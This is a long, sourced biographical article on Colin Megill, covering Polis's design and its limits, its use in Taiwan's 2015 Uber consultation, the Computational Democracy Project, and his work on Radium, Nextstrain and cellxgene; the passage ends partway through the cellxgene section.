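# Colin Megill, co-founder of Polis and the Computational Democracy Project

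## The founding of Polis in Seattle, 2011 to 2014

Colin Megill is an American software designer and a co-founder of Polis, an open-source program that maps the opinions of large groups. Participants write short statements about a topic and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. The software groups people who vote similarly and identifies the statements that have support in every group. Megill built Polis in Seattle in the early 2010s with Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren, at first as a commercial product. Volunteers and officials in Taiwan later adopted it for consultations on new rules, and a US nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project, now maintains it.

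### From international relations to programming

Little about Megill's life before Polis is on record, and most of it comes from Megill himself. The fullest account is NetDem's *Innovating Democracy with Colin Megill* (2019), an interview from a November 2018 event of the Netherlands Institute for Multiparty Democracy. In it, Megill traced his interest in collective decision-making to his last two years at the University of Connecticut, when the standard models of political decision-making left him feeling alienated and he began to think about alternatives. The interviewers said his academic background was in international relations. This is consistent with a 2014 mention of a social science background in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, but neither source includes a degree or a year.

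The Dutch interviewers wrote that Megill had no training in software and taught himself to program. They also mentioned that he had built browser applications and trained teams for some very large brands, but gave no names or dates. On his website, Megill dates the start of his work on software for exploring complex data to 2011. He lists no earlier employer, so what he did for a living before Polis is not yet known.

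Polis was meant to solve a problem raised by the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. Protesters used the internet to gather crowds very quickly, but a crowd that had assembled online had no good way of finding out what its members wanted. Megill wondered what was supposed to happen next, since, as he told NetDem, "you can't write a constitution on Twitter".

Accounts differ on which other events pushed him. On his website, Megill pairs the Arab Spring with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality. The 2014 profile pairs it with the financial crisis and leaves Occupy out. The Coral Project, which made commenting tools for news sites and employed Megill on some of its interface work, added Iran's Green Revolution of 2009 and 2010. Contributors to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, name the Green Revolution and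 Occupy but not the Arab Spring. Megill probably told the same story slightly differently over the years. In all of these accounts, he had in mind a large, decentralised movement whose members had few ways to talk to each other.

### A company of three

Megill met Bjorkegren, a former software developer at Amazon, and they then brought in Small, a programs and systems analyst at Seattle's Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center. Megill was chief executive and worked mainly on the product's interface and design. He credited Small with helping the team find and implement its algorithms early on. Bjorkegren's contribution is less clear because the profile that introduced the three founders includes little about him beyond his previous employer.

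According to Megill, the most time-consuming job was working out how to display the results. The founders wanted to show the views of hundreds or thousands of people in a small space on a screen, in a form that ordinary participants could read. Early prototypes drew lines between dots to show who was connected to whom, producing a tangle the team called the "ball of doom". The team took about a year to get from there to a display that worked. They read Edward Tufte, the writer on information design, borrowed heavily from cartography, and eventually gave position, colour, shape and opacity each a settled meaning. People who tried the prototypes enjoyed watching themselves move closer to their "tribe" as they voted.

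Polis showed participants the chart they appeared in while they were still voting, whereas many other companies in 2014 ran clustering algorithms on customer data and gave the charts to analysts. Megill told GeekWire that his company might be the first to combine machine learning, interactive graphics and real-time updates in this way. No one appears to have verified this.

The founders paid for all this themselves, and Megill later said they had given up a lot of income to do it. They had conceived Polis as a tool for political leaders, and imagined whole cities using it, with millions of people reacting to one another in the same space. They wanted someone on a stage to be able to start a conversation (Polis's word for one consultation on one topic) in under ten seconds. But Megill pointed out that politicians adopt technology slowly, so the company decided to build a following elsewhere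 first. Its early users worked in data science and market research, or wanted a replacement for the comment threads under articles.

The sales pitch changed to suit them. By April 2014, Megill's favorite feature was an interface that let other programs open conversations automatically. A developer releasing a new product could send a link to a random subset of its users and get an alert when the voting slowed. The profile includes no customer names or revenue figures, so it is unclear how well the business did. At the end of 2015, the Coral Project still presented Polis as a commenting tool, though volunteers in Taiwan had by then put it to the political use its founders originally had in mind.

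### Three starting dates

Sources disagree about when Polis began, mostly because they are dating different events. Megill gives 2011, when he started his own work in the field. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, a paper Megill co-wrote about the method, put the initial development in 2012. Lodewijk Gelauff (2026), a researcher affiliated with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, dates the first contributions to the code to the same year in *It Takes Three to Converse*. Some reference works give a release date of 13 October 2012, which appears to come from the first change saved in the code's public history. A first saved change is not a release in the usual sense, since there may have been nothing yet for an outsider to use.

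In the April 2014 profile, Megill said the three founders had spent the past year and a half turning prototypes into a product, which also points to a start in October 2012. Some later papers nonetheless give 2014 as the founding year, perhaps because that profile is the oldest item in Megill's list of press coverage. Most likely, the idea dates from 2011, coding began in late 2012, and the company was publicly known by spring 2014. None of these accounts gives the date when the founders legally formed the company.

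### From votes to a map

The convener, the person or body that sets up a conversation, describes the topic and writes some opening statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Gelauff found a median of 23 such statements across 119 conversations. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also contribute statements of up to 140 characters, which go out to other participants either immediately or once the convener has approved them. Participants can't reply to one another, because the founders wanted to make it harder for one person to drag everyone off topic.

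The software chooses each participant's next statement by a weighted random draw. A statement's weight rises with its share of agree votes and with how strongly it separates people on the map, and falls if many people pass on it. A new statement gets a ninefold bonus that fades as votes come in. Polis multiplies these factors and squares the result, which magnifies the differences between statements. Gelauff calculated that, other things being equal, a statement with ten agree votes out of ten weighs 121 times as much as one with ten disagree votes out of ten. Participants therefore tend to stop seeing unpopular statements. Until January 2018 every statement had the same chance of being drawn, and a bug made the chances equal again between March 2025 and July 2026.

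The votes go into a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. According to Small and colleagues, an agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, and the next step can't handle missing values, so Polis fills each one with the average of the votes that the statement received. If eight people agreed with a statement and two disagreed, everyone who never saw it gets a 0.6. The software also drops participants with fewer than seven votes because they provide too little data. The founders admit that this threshold, which they chose from experience, is somewhat arbitrary.

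If the conversation has 100 statements, each participant's votes become a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space with 100 dimensions, which nobody can picture. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique more than a century old, finds the direction through this cloud of points along which the participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A participant's positions along these two directions become the coordinates of a dot on a flat map. People who voted alike end up close together, and all the map's meaning is in the distances between dots. *The Polis visualisation*, a short University of Melbourne guide for lay readers, explains that neither axis stands for any particular statement.

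Flattening the votes onto a two-dimensional map loses much of the variation in them. In a large 2015 conversation about Uber in Taiwan, one axis captured 22% of the variation and the other 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. That is not unusual for opinion data, but it means that two participants who appear close together on the map may have voted differently.

Filling the holes with averages also makes people who cast only a few votes look like moderates, because their rows are mostly averages and their dots drift to the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying a dot's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements the person voted on. The dot of someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 moves twice as far from the centre. The founders call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc", and note that the weighted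 draw breaks one of its assumptions, because people tend to see the most divisive statements early and so their first few votes already push them outwards.

Polis uses k-means clustering to find the groups. This method puts a chosen number of centre points on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the membership stops changing. To save computing time, Polis first condenses the participants into as many as 100 small clumps and then groups the clumps. It tries every number of centres from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, a score that is high when people sit close to their own group and far from the others. The display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row, which keeps the groups from flickering as votes come in.

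Once the groups are formed, Polis describes each one by the statements its members are unusually likely to agree with. For each statement, it divides the rate of agreement inside the group by the rate outside it. If 80% agree inside the group and 20% agree outside it, the ratio is four, and the statement is a good candidate for explaining what that group thinks. Polis weights the ratio by the number of votes behind it, so that a chance result among a few voters doesn't define a whole group.

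### Scoring agreement across groups

A plain count of votes would let the biggest group decide what everyone agrees on. Polis has a separate score to prevent this, group-informed consensus, which the 2021 paper calls "group-aware consensus". For each group the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement, as

(agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted yet an estimate of one half, and they stop a handful of votes from producing a flat 0% or 100%.

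For example, twelve people might fall into two groups, ten in group A and two in group B, and all vote on two statements, X and Y.

| Statement | Group A (10 people) | Group B (2 people) | Agree votes overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 agree: 11/12 = 0.92 | 0 agree: 1/4 = 0.25 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 0.23 |
| Y | 7 agree: 8/12 = 0.67 | 2 agree: 3/4 = 0.75 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0.50 |

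X wins on total votes but has a much lower score, because the score is calculated by multiplication and one low number makes the whole product small. The two members of group B therefore outweigh the three extra people in group A who prefer X. This is what Small and colleagues mean when they write that the score guards against a tyranny of the majority.

A statement that nobody has voted on scores one half times one half, or 0.25, which is slightly better than X with ten supporters out of twelve. The score does protect minorities, but smaller groups have less power to block a statement. Two people who unanimously reject a statement lower their group's estimate to 0.25, whereas a hundred lower theirs to about 0.01. Each extra group also multiplies the score by a number below one, so the score can be used to rank statements within a conversation but not to compare one conversation with another.

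### Technical limits

The founders published a list of Polis's weaknesses. Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. It does badly with narrow yes-or-no questions, which leave nothing to map, and with questions that ask people to rank priorities, since agreeing with a statement doesn't show how much someone cares about it. Statements submitted early get more votes than later ones. Moderators can introduce bias by removing statements, and the method more or less relies on their goodwill.

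Davide Grossi, a computer scientist at the University of Groningen whose research had funding from a Dutch Polis project, criticises the mathematics Polis uses. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for binary data such as agree-or-disagree votes. Polis also lets participants pass, and the technique treats a pass as a measured midpoint between yes and no, which it hardly is. The technique will still produce a map from any table of numbers. It minimises the total squared distance between the participants and their positions on the map, and Grossi asks whether that goal can be defended on democratic grounds. He has a similar worry about k-means, which can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

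Grossi also says that filling in missing votes may be crude, and that it is problematic in a democratic setting, because it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. The problem grows with the share of votes that are missing. In Gelauff's data, the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations with a small, closed set, but only 15% in open-ended ones, where participants keep adding statements. A typical participant's row of votes in an open-ended conversation therefore consists mostly of averages. Grossi doesn't show that this made the results of any particular conversation wrong, and proposes fairer methods as a research problem.

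Gelauff collected data from 271 conversations and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clean record, with almost 6.9 million votes between them. Polis can report only two to five groups, so it cannot conclude that a public is undivided. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. A headline such as "the public split into two camps" may therefore reflect the software's minimum rather than the public.

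People also cannot reproduce the groups from the data that Polis lets them download. Each time new votes arrive, the software starts its calculation from the previous result instead of from scratch, which is fast and keeps the map stable. The final groups therefore depend on the order in which votes and moderation decisions came in, but the download preserves only the end state. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, with the same settings, the number of groups matched the official one in 70 of 112 conversations, went up in 33 and went down in 9. Gelauff does not call the new numbers more correct, but the difference is a problem if a government has already announced how many groups there are.

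The same problem affects the consensus score, which is calculated from whatever groups the software has found. Suppose the twelve voters had cast the same votes, but the software had divided them into two groups of six, each with five people from the old group A and one from the old group B. X would have five supporters out of six in both groups and score 0.56, beating Y, which would have four out of six in one group and five out of six in the other and score 0.47. No real clustering would split people that way on these two statements alone, but group membership depends on the whole vote matrix, averages included, and a shift in the groups can reorder the list of statements that everyone supposedly agrees on. Gelauff advises conveners to wait until voting has closed, clean the data and run their own analysis on the complete set of votes.

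## Taiwan, open source and the nonprofit, 2014 to 2021

### A message to Poplus

Polis reached Taiwan through Poplus, an international network of civic technologists who shared code. Megill posted a form there asking whether anyone wanted to work with Polis, which he told NetDem was "just shooting in the dark". Chia-Liang Kao, who had co-founded g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of Taiwanese volunteer programmers who build civic software, answered. He put the Polis team in touch with Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister.

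Tang recalled that Kao recommended Polis partly because he knew Megill in person. That doesn't quite fit a message to strangers, though the two men may have met after it. Tang also said the volunteers wanted the Polis team to publish its source code, a motive Megill's story leaves out. They thought the team would see the point of doing so if large governments were going to use the software. Neither account has a date, but vTaiwan was using Polis by the summer of 2015, so the introduction probably happened in 2014 or early 2015.

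Kao first tried Polis with the organisers of Taiwan's open-source conferences, who were stuck on an issue that divided their community. Polis broke the deadlock by showing them where the camps agreed. This account comes from Liz Barry's article *vTaiwan* (2016), which did much to introduce the Taiwanese work to English-speaking readers. Barry thanked both Tang and Megill for their help with the article and later became an officer of the nonprofit behind Polis, so it is a sympathetic account.

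### vTaiwan before Polis

In spring 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days over a trade deal with Beijing, and volunteers ran public deliberations in the surrounding streets. The protest, known as the Sunflower Movement, left the government with very little credibility. That December Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio who handled technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally. The volunteers built vTaiwan in a few weeks and set its rules. Tsai made sure ministries answered questions within seven days. According to Barry, Tsai also offered to let the results bind the government, although in practice the government could reject a point of consensus if it explained why.

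The first version of vTaiwan ran on Discourse, a web forum. Three volunteers moderated it full time, and a typical consultation reached only tens of people. Even so, a consultation on closely held companies opened on 1 February 2015, and parliament passed the agreed position into law on 1 May. The Computational Democracy Project's short case study, *vTaiwan*, calls the Uber consultation of August 2015 the first test of vTaiwan, but it was more likely the first big test of Polis within vTaiwan, which had already produced a law.

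The forum didn't suit the Uber debate. Tang said that vTaiwan had drawn its legitimacy from getting every domestic stakeholder to attend and agree on a working group, so that neither the press nor parliament could dismiss the outcome, but that this did not work for Uber. The volunteers also expected more comments than anyone could read. In an interview with the geographer Yu-shan Tseng (Tseng and Tang, 2018), Tang said vTaiwan used Polis for topics likely to attract many people with strong opinions, and forums or questionnaires for the rest.

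### The Uber consultation

The consultation took place in the summer of 2015. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* describes a four-week survey that fed into a livestreamed public meeting on 27 August, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, also gives August 2015. Accounts that date the case to 2018 have probably confused its date with that of its best-known academic description, *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which used UberX as its case study. A message in g0v's chat archive announced the preprint on 5 July 2018.

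UberX let drivers without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars, and the consultation asked people how they felt about that. The instructions on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars") told participants to begin each statement with "I feel", to put separate feelings in separate statements and not to ask questions. A note added that the system was meant to find a diverse range of groups and the opinions they had in common, not to count people.

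Much of the work was manual. Tang told Tseng that the team usually started with nine statements: three about the participants (such as whether they had ever used Uber), three about positions (such as whether insurance mattered) and three wishes, which included the demands of lobbyists. The team got them by asking each stakeholder for the one thing they most wanted to include. Polis allowed only one moderator at the time, so Tang watched the queue almost constantly and approved new statements one at a time. Tang rejected about half of the submitted statements, mostly because they were duplicates. This gave a single volunteer a large say in what the public voted on.

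Sources give different figures for the turnout. Moats and Tseng's independent study *Sorting a Public?*, based on daily data from the consultation, gives 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 participants, of whom 1,238 remained after the software dropped those who had cast too few votes, and 98 statements after moderation. Shareable reports 3,000 participants and the Bertelsmann Stiftung more than 4,500. The larger numbers may include people who opened the page without voting. Moats and Tseng's count is the most reliable because it comes with a matching number of votes.

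The participants were not a random sample. The organisers invited groups of taxi and Uber drivers, bought Facebook advertisements to reach different regions and a mix of men and women, and stopped recruiting when they thought they had enough people. Small and colleagues compare the turnout favourably with an opinion poll's, but a poll can represent a population because of how it selects respondents, and a large number of volunteers can't make up for the lack of such selection. A company with a stake in the outcome could also mobilise its customers. In a later vTaiwan consultation on Airbnb, the company emailed its members in Taiwan two days before voting closed, which brought in many new participants.

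Polis found two groups, one for Uber and one against. Opponents thought UberX was unsafe and competed unfairly with taxis, while supporters preferred its service and thought its drivers drove more carefully. According to Tang, both sides moderated their language after about a week. Opponents began to argue that the transport ministry had a duty to fine all unlicensed drivers, whoever they worked for. Supporters began to point out that city taxi drivers had to join one fleet or another, whereas Uber let drivers work with several, and this won over some taxi drivers.

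Tang credited the design for such shifts, telling MIT Technology Review that people stop wasting time on divisive statements "if you show people the face of the crowd" and take away the reply button. That is plausible, but Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no study had compared how people behave with and without the map.

Small and colleagues single out one statement as the great success of the consultation, that the government should use the challenge from Uber to improve the supervision of taxis, so that taxi passengers and drivers would enjoy the same quality of service. According to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, nishio's page of translated excerpts, it had 95% support across all groups. Both sides also agreed that UberX drivers should have liability insurance covering their passengers. Some of the other popular statements are hard to disagree with,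 such as that safety is the top priority. Agreement also depended on wording. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve.

Tang considered a conversation successful if more than about three statements had high consensus scores, and said that otherwise the team could run it for another week. This rule also made the team more likely to find consensus than a fixed end date would have.

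Moats and Tseng raise a different objection, that Polis can hide other ways of dividing the public because it always reports at least two groups and ignores the text of the statements. They read the statements in the order people submitted them, and found more varied positions and more potential for dialogue than the split into two camps suggests. On the map that Small and colleagues published, they see one broad spectrum with two poles instead of two separate clusters.

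### From votes to rules

The vote was only the first of vTaiwan's four stages. Scholars and officials responded to the results in a broadcast meeting, and stakeholders then met in person with facilitators from g0v and the government. Finally, the government said which points it would adopt. Barry lists four that it pledged to ratify:

- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis booked through an app could operate freely if they did not undercut existing meters.
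- Booking apps would have to display the car, the driver, an estimated fare and customer ratings.
- The Ministry of Finance would receive tax reports for each ride.

Only some of these rules can be traced to the Polis votes. Small and colleagues show the fifteen statements with the most agreement. One says that all transport services should collect passenger ratings, and another that Uber has a responsibility to address Taiwan's tax problem. Both fit the rules. But none of the fifteen mentions yellow paint or taxi meters, so the rules on those probably came from the meetings or from officials. Three of the fifteen call for insurance, which is missing from Barry's list.

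The results also took time. Tang said at one point that UberX had not yet met the agreed conditions on tax, registration and insurance, and in August 2016 Barry was still expecting the first city pilots. Tang later described Uber as a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts metered fares. Tang added that the same law lets carers in rural areas form co-operatives and earn extra money by driving passengers. Moats and Tseng agree that the consultation had a real effect, and report that the transport ministry revised several clauses in regulations and acts. The people in the meetings still had to write the compromise themselves, but Polis gave them an agenda and showed officials where a compromise might hold.

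### The claim of 80%

vTaiwan claims that 26 issues had gone through its process by August 2018 and that 80% of them, or about 21, led to government action. Many others have repeated this, including Harvard in an online case study. The claim does not define government action, which could mean anything from a new law to a minor administrative step.

It is also weaker evidence about Polis than its frequent use in articles about Polis suggests. Tang confirmed to Tseng that some of the consultations did not use Polis to collect opinions. Tsai recalled telling the hackathon that she was already working on the bills she wanted people to discuss, so the government would probably have acted on some of them anyway. vTaiwan also concentrated on issues with an online component, a narrow part of government business.

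Later research supports the claim for Uber but doesn't settle most of the other cases. Moats and Tseng chose Uber because writers so often cite it as vTaiwan's greatest success, which makes it a poor guide to the average vTaiwan case. The other example writers often cite is online alcohol sales. Barry credits vTaiwan with ending a six-year deadlock on them within three to five months, in early 2016. Small and colleagues write that facilitators in Taiwan used Polis on hundreds of issues. They don't list the issues, but may be counting those on Join, a much larger government platform that later adopted Polis.

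### Opening the code

Polis was still closed-source when Taiwan used it to discuss Uber. The company released the code at the g0v summit in Taipei in May 2016, according to a mirrored copy of Megill's website, which also lists a talk he gave there on Polis in Taiwan. Barry wrote that August that the company had recently opened the code after years of close work with the vTaiwan team, and that this would allow governments to rely on Polis in the long term. g0v had wanted the code opened, but it is unclear how much its pressure influenced the decision.

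A government has good reasons to ask for open code. If officials base a rule on a Polis result, they may have to explain how the software produced it, and opponents will want to check. A government that can run its own copy can also keep using Polis if the small Seattle company behind it goes out of business, and can store its citizens' votes on its own servers. Megill's website mentions separate installations by Taiwan's government and the city of Amsterdam.

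Tseng had searched the public code for the word "algorithm" and found nothing. In their interview, Tang pointed to the file that forms the groups and explained that it used standard statistics. Tang also said that Polis was not AI in the sense of deep learning, and that "AI-powered" was a marketing choice by "Colin and friends". Barry had told her readers in 2016 that Polis depended on neural networks. Anyone able to read the code could now see that it didn't, though most citizens still have to trust someone else to read it for them.

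Polis is released under AGPLv3, an open-source licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version online to offer its source code to the site's users. The ordinary GPL requires people to share their changes only when they give others copies of the program, which a website can avoid doing. Under AGPLv3, a ministry that changed how Polis forms groups and ran the new version online would have to offer users that version's source code. The licence covers only the software, so it would not require the ministry to publish the votes.

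Megill told NetDem that the founders had lost income because open-source work takes time that a developer could spend on paid work, but he gave no figures. People also expect developers to maintain the code they release. He argued that governments that want tools like Polis need to invest in them.

### From company to nonprofit

The Computational Democracy Project's *About Us* says the organisation began in 2018 as a nonprofit continuation of Polis's open-source work. Megill's website says the organisation changed from a company to a nonprofit "between 2018 and 2020", and that he moved from chief executive of the company to the board of the nonprofit. NetDem still called him chief executive when it interviewed him in November 2018.

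Tax records explain the two sets of dates. Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of US nonprofits, has a filing that puts the formation in 2018 under the legal name Math & Democracy, with the Computational Democracy Project (CompDem) as its trading name. The same filing covers the organisation's earlier income:

| Year | Gifts and grants | Income from services and similar activities | Investment income | Total |
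|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0 | $0 | $11 | $11 |
| 2021 | $650,000 | $180,452 | $22 | $830,474 |
| 2022 | $400,000 | $0 | $169 | $400,169 |

CompDem existed on paper from 2018 but had almost no income in 2020 and only became a going concern in 2021. It is hard to say who funded it. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists $650,000 from Fidelity's charitable fund and $250,000 from Vanguard's. The Fidelity sum exactly matches the gifts CompDem received in 2021. Both funds hold money for individual donors and pass it on at their suggestion, so the donors' names do not appear.

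Cause IQ's list of officers, which combines several years, shows Small as president with pay of $112,000 and Megill as unpaid president and treasurer. It also lists Lynette Shaw, a complex systems researcher at the University of Michigan, as secretary and Barry as treasurer and chief operating officer, both unpaid. In its description of its work in 2022, the organisation calls Megill board president. Megill therefore gave up day-to-day management for a time but kept a senior office, and by 2024 he was back as paid executive director.

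The company continued to exist after the nonprofit was founded. In their 2021 paper, Small and Megill listed both CompDem and Polis Technologies Inc as affiliations, Bjorkegren and Timo Erkkilä listed only the company, and Shaw listed CompDem and the University of Michigan.

### The 2021 paper

The paper appeared in *Recerca*, a Spanish journal of philosophy and social thought, about nine years after the founders began writing the code. Megill calls it the foundational paper for Polis as a method. The journal received it on 26 October 2020 and accepted it on 29 April 2021. The journal also lists a request for revisions two weeks after the acceptance, so it may have swapped those two dates. Megill presented the work that spring at seminars in Oxford, in Toulouse and at the MIT Media Lab. On 4 October he announced that the paper had been published.

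Small and colleagues argue in the paper that Polis can be a research tool as well as a way to consult the public, which reflects Shaw's field. Surveys produce numbers but limit people to the questions a researcher thought of, while focus groups let people speak freely but are hard to generalise from. Small and colleagues present Polis as a middle way, because participants write the statements and the software can still count their votes. They also point out that Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without changes, since it never analyses the language of a statement.

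The paper concludes that Polis has helped governments break through gridlock and pass national legislation. All five authors belonged to the company or the nonprofit, and the only case they work through in detail is the Uber consultation, which was six years old by then.

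## Software for web developers and biologists, 2014 to 2021

Megill had other work for much of his time as chief executive of Polis. In 2015 he promoted web development tools for a Seattle consultancy. That August, while vTaiwan was using Polis for the Uber consultation, he appeared on a podcast for web developers to discuss how to style web pages. He later wrote software for tracking viruses and then for studying cells. The founders paid for Polis themselves, so these jobs may have helped Megill afford it, but that is a guess.

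### Radium and Victory

Megill wrote for the blog of Formidable Labs, a software consultancy, and spoke at conferences about its tools. His job title and dates there are not on record. His website lists the talks but doesn't otherwise mention the company.

Most websites keep their colours, fonts and spacing in separate files written in a language called CSS. A CSS rule applies to every matching element on a page, so a developer who restyles one list may accidentally restyle another. On large sites, people become afraid to delete old rules. Formidable made Radium to avoid these problems. It was an add-on for React, Facebook's library for building pages out of self-contained components such as buttons. Radium put each component's styling inside the component, where it couldn't affect anything else. React could already do this for simple styles, and Radium added support for harder cases, such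 as a button that changes colour when the mouse is over it or a layout that adapts to a narrow screen.

In *Inline Styles are the Future* (2015), Megill wrote that Radium took about two months to build and that a talk by Christopher Chedeau, a Facebook engineer, had inspired it. He didn't name the programmers. His colleague Alex Lande wrote "I built Radium" in the summary of his 2015 conference talk, *react inline styles and the future of css*. Lande reused the text in *React Inline Styles and the Future of CSS* (2016) but changed "I" to "we". Megill was clearly one of Radium's main promoters, but it is unclear how much of the code he wrote.

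Megill's talk at CSS Conf in New York in June 2015 was titled "Inline styles are about to kill CSS". CSS-Tricks, a website for web developers, mentioned the talk in a long article on the debate, and reported hearing him say that his team used no CSS on "big stuff" and saw no performance problems. The article lists more objections to inline styles than arguments for them, including that browsers can store and reuse a CSS file and that CSS is easy to learn. In March, Megill had himself called one flaw "fundamentally unacceptable". If a server prepared the page in advance, mouse effects and narrow-screen layouts didn't work until the page's JavaScript had loaded.

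Formidable stopped developing Radium a little over four years after Chedeau's talk, when the library had about 80 contributors. Writing styles in JavaScript had caught on, but through newer libraries, and it had not replaced CSS. Nearform's *Placing Radium Into Maintenance Mode* explains that Formidable had found more flexible tools for its client work.

Victory is a library of ready-made chart parts for React. Formidable credits it to Lauren Eastridge, a former analytical chemist who joined the company in 2013. In an article now on the website of Nearform, another software company, Eastridge explained that React and D3, a popular charting library, clashed because they changed the page in incompatible ways. Victory uses D3 for the mathematics and leaves most of the rest to React. Eastridge thanked three colleagues in the article, but not Megill. In May 2015 Megill wrote an article on combining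 React with D3, also on the Nearform site, in which he said D3 was one of the reasons he became a developer. He presented Victory at conferences in Bratislava and Boston that November.

### From flu to Nextstrain

Megill's work with biologists began in 2014 with a weekend evening project during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He and others built a web page that automatically updated the number of cases and deaths. Trevor Bedford, who studied virus evolution at Seattle's Fred Hutch, shared it on Twitter on 13 October and credited Megill "et al." Megill and Bedford may have come into contact through Small, who also worked at Fred Hutch.

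Bedford was then starting a website called nextflu with Richard Neher, a physicist and computational biologist in Germany. It tracked the evolution of seasonal flu, and the World Health Organization came to use it when choosing strains for the yearly vaccine. Neher and Bedford alone wrote the 2015 paper describing the site, *nextflu*. They then built a first version of Nextstrain, which tracked the evolution of Ebola and Zika.

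Megill says he worked with Bedford's laboratory between 2015 and 2017, but the other evidence starts later. The laboratory advertised for a programmer on its blog in April 2016. In May, Fred Hutch's *Real-time tool for predicting outbreaks advances in Open Science Prize competition* (2016) reported that Bedford and Neher still did all the coding themselves. By August, Bedford had named Megill in Bedford Lab's *summer 2016* as one of the people rewriting the software. Megill may have helped informally in 2015, but he probably did most of his programming from mid-2016.

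The team rewrote nextflu because its code had become messy as it grew and adapting it to another virus took a lot of skilled work. The new version, Nextstrain, used mostly the same code for every virus, with a thin layer for each one's peculiarities. It opened on 28 February 2017. In Bedford Lab's *nextstrain launch*, Bedford credited its new features to "clever and dedicated work" by Megill and James Hadfield, who had recently joined the laboratory. Neher wrote on the Neher Lab website that Megill had put together much of the front end, the part that users see, and had taught the team React. Pavel Sagulenko wrote the program that dates the viruses' family trees, and Charlton Callender built the database. Nextstrain draws its displays with React and D3, the two tools Megill had been explaining to web developers in 2015.

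### What a tree and a map show together

A virus makes small copying errors as it spreads and passes them on to its descendants. If the viruses from two patients share many errors, they probably have a recent common ancestor, and software can use this to draw a family tree. The software then uses the dates and locations of the samples to estimate when each branch split off and where the ancestors were.

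In March 2017 Bedford credited Megill with improving the link between Nextstrain's map and its tree, and gave the spread of Ebola across West Africa as an example. If most of the viruses on one branch of the tree come from Sierra Leone, but those on a twig near its end come from Liberia, someone probably carried Ebola from Sierra Leone to Liberia at about the time the twig split off. Nextstrain then draws a line between the two countries on its map. Case counts, like those on the page Megill helped build in 2014, can show that both countries have Ebola but not which way it travelled.

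Genomes that scientists shared early in the Ebola epidemic helped confirm that people were catching the virus from one another and not repeatedly from bats, according to Fred Hutch's *Open Science Prize goes to software tool for tracking viral outbreaks* (2017). Repeated infections from animals would probably have produced several distantly related branches of the virus's family tree. Hadfield, Megill and colleagues reported in *Nextstrain* (2018) that their software could analyse 1,581 genomes from the epidemic in under two hours on a laptop.

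The lines on the map are estimates that depend on who collected samples. If a country sequences few of its cases, a virus that passed through it may appear to have jumped directly between its neighbours. Hadfield and colleagues warn that gaps in the data can hide transmission links. Nextstrain uses paler colours for less certain locations, and the team left some estimates off the map.

### Credit and use in the pandemic

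Nextstrain won the first Open Science Prize on the day the new site opened. The prize was worth $230,000 and drew 96 entries. The US National Institutes of Health, one of its sponsors, credited a team led by Bedford and Neher in *Open Science Prize announces epidemic tracking tool as grand prize winner* (2017) and didn't mention Megill. Neher mentioned him in a tweet the same day, and a slide in Bedford Lab's *Nextstrain.org* lists him in a development team of six. He is the second of nine authors on the 2018 paper in the journal *Bioinformatics*, which doesn't list each author's contributions.

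Megill and Hadfield are best described as the main early developers of Nextstrain's interface. Nextstrain's documentation lists Megill among 21 people who built it, but Nextstrain names only Bedford and Neher as founders. Serendipidata's *Can data visualization be used to track the evolution of COVID-19*, a blog post by a volunteer contributor, overstates his role by calling him a co-creator.

By his own dates, Megill had left before COVID-19. The first post about the new coronavirus on the blog of Bedford's lab is dated 31 January 2020, and on 13 March the data visualisation designer Shirley Wu interviewed Megill about how to read the tool. In *Nextstrain automates real-time phylogenetic analysis of open data*, Andrews, Chang and colleagues (2026) write that Nextstrain's analyses have informed public health responses to COVID-19, mpox and avian flu. They are Nextstrain's developers and collaborators,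 so this is not an independent assessment. Nextstrain now covers 21 viruses and tuberculosis, and the team has reorganised much of the software since 2018. Megill therefore contributed indirectly to its use in the pandemic, through the interface that others went on to develop.

### cellxgene

Nearly all the cells in a human body contain the same genes, but a nerve cell and a liver cell use different ones. Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of a very large number of cells. They store the results in a table of numbers with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The largest tables have millions of rows and tens of thousands of columns, and most of the numbers are zero.

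cellxgene (pronounced "cell by gene") lets biologists explore these tables in a web browser without programming. Megill, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *cellxgene*, explain that specialists in computing used to analyse the data and email static pictures to the experimental biologists, who often understood the cells better but couldn't look any further into the data. With cellxgene, both can work with the full results.

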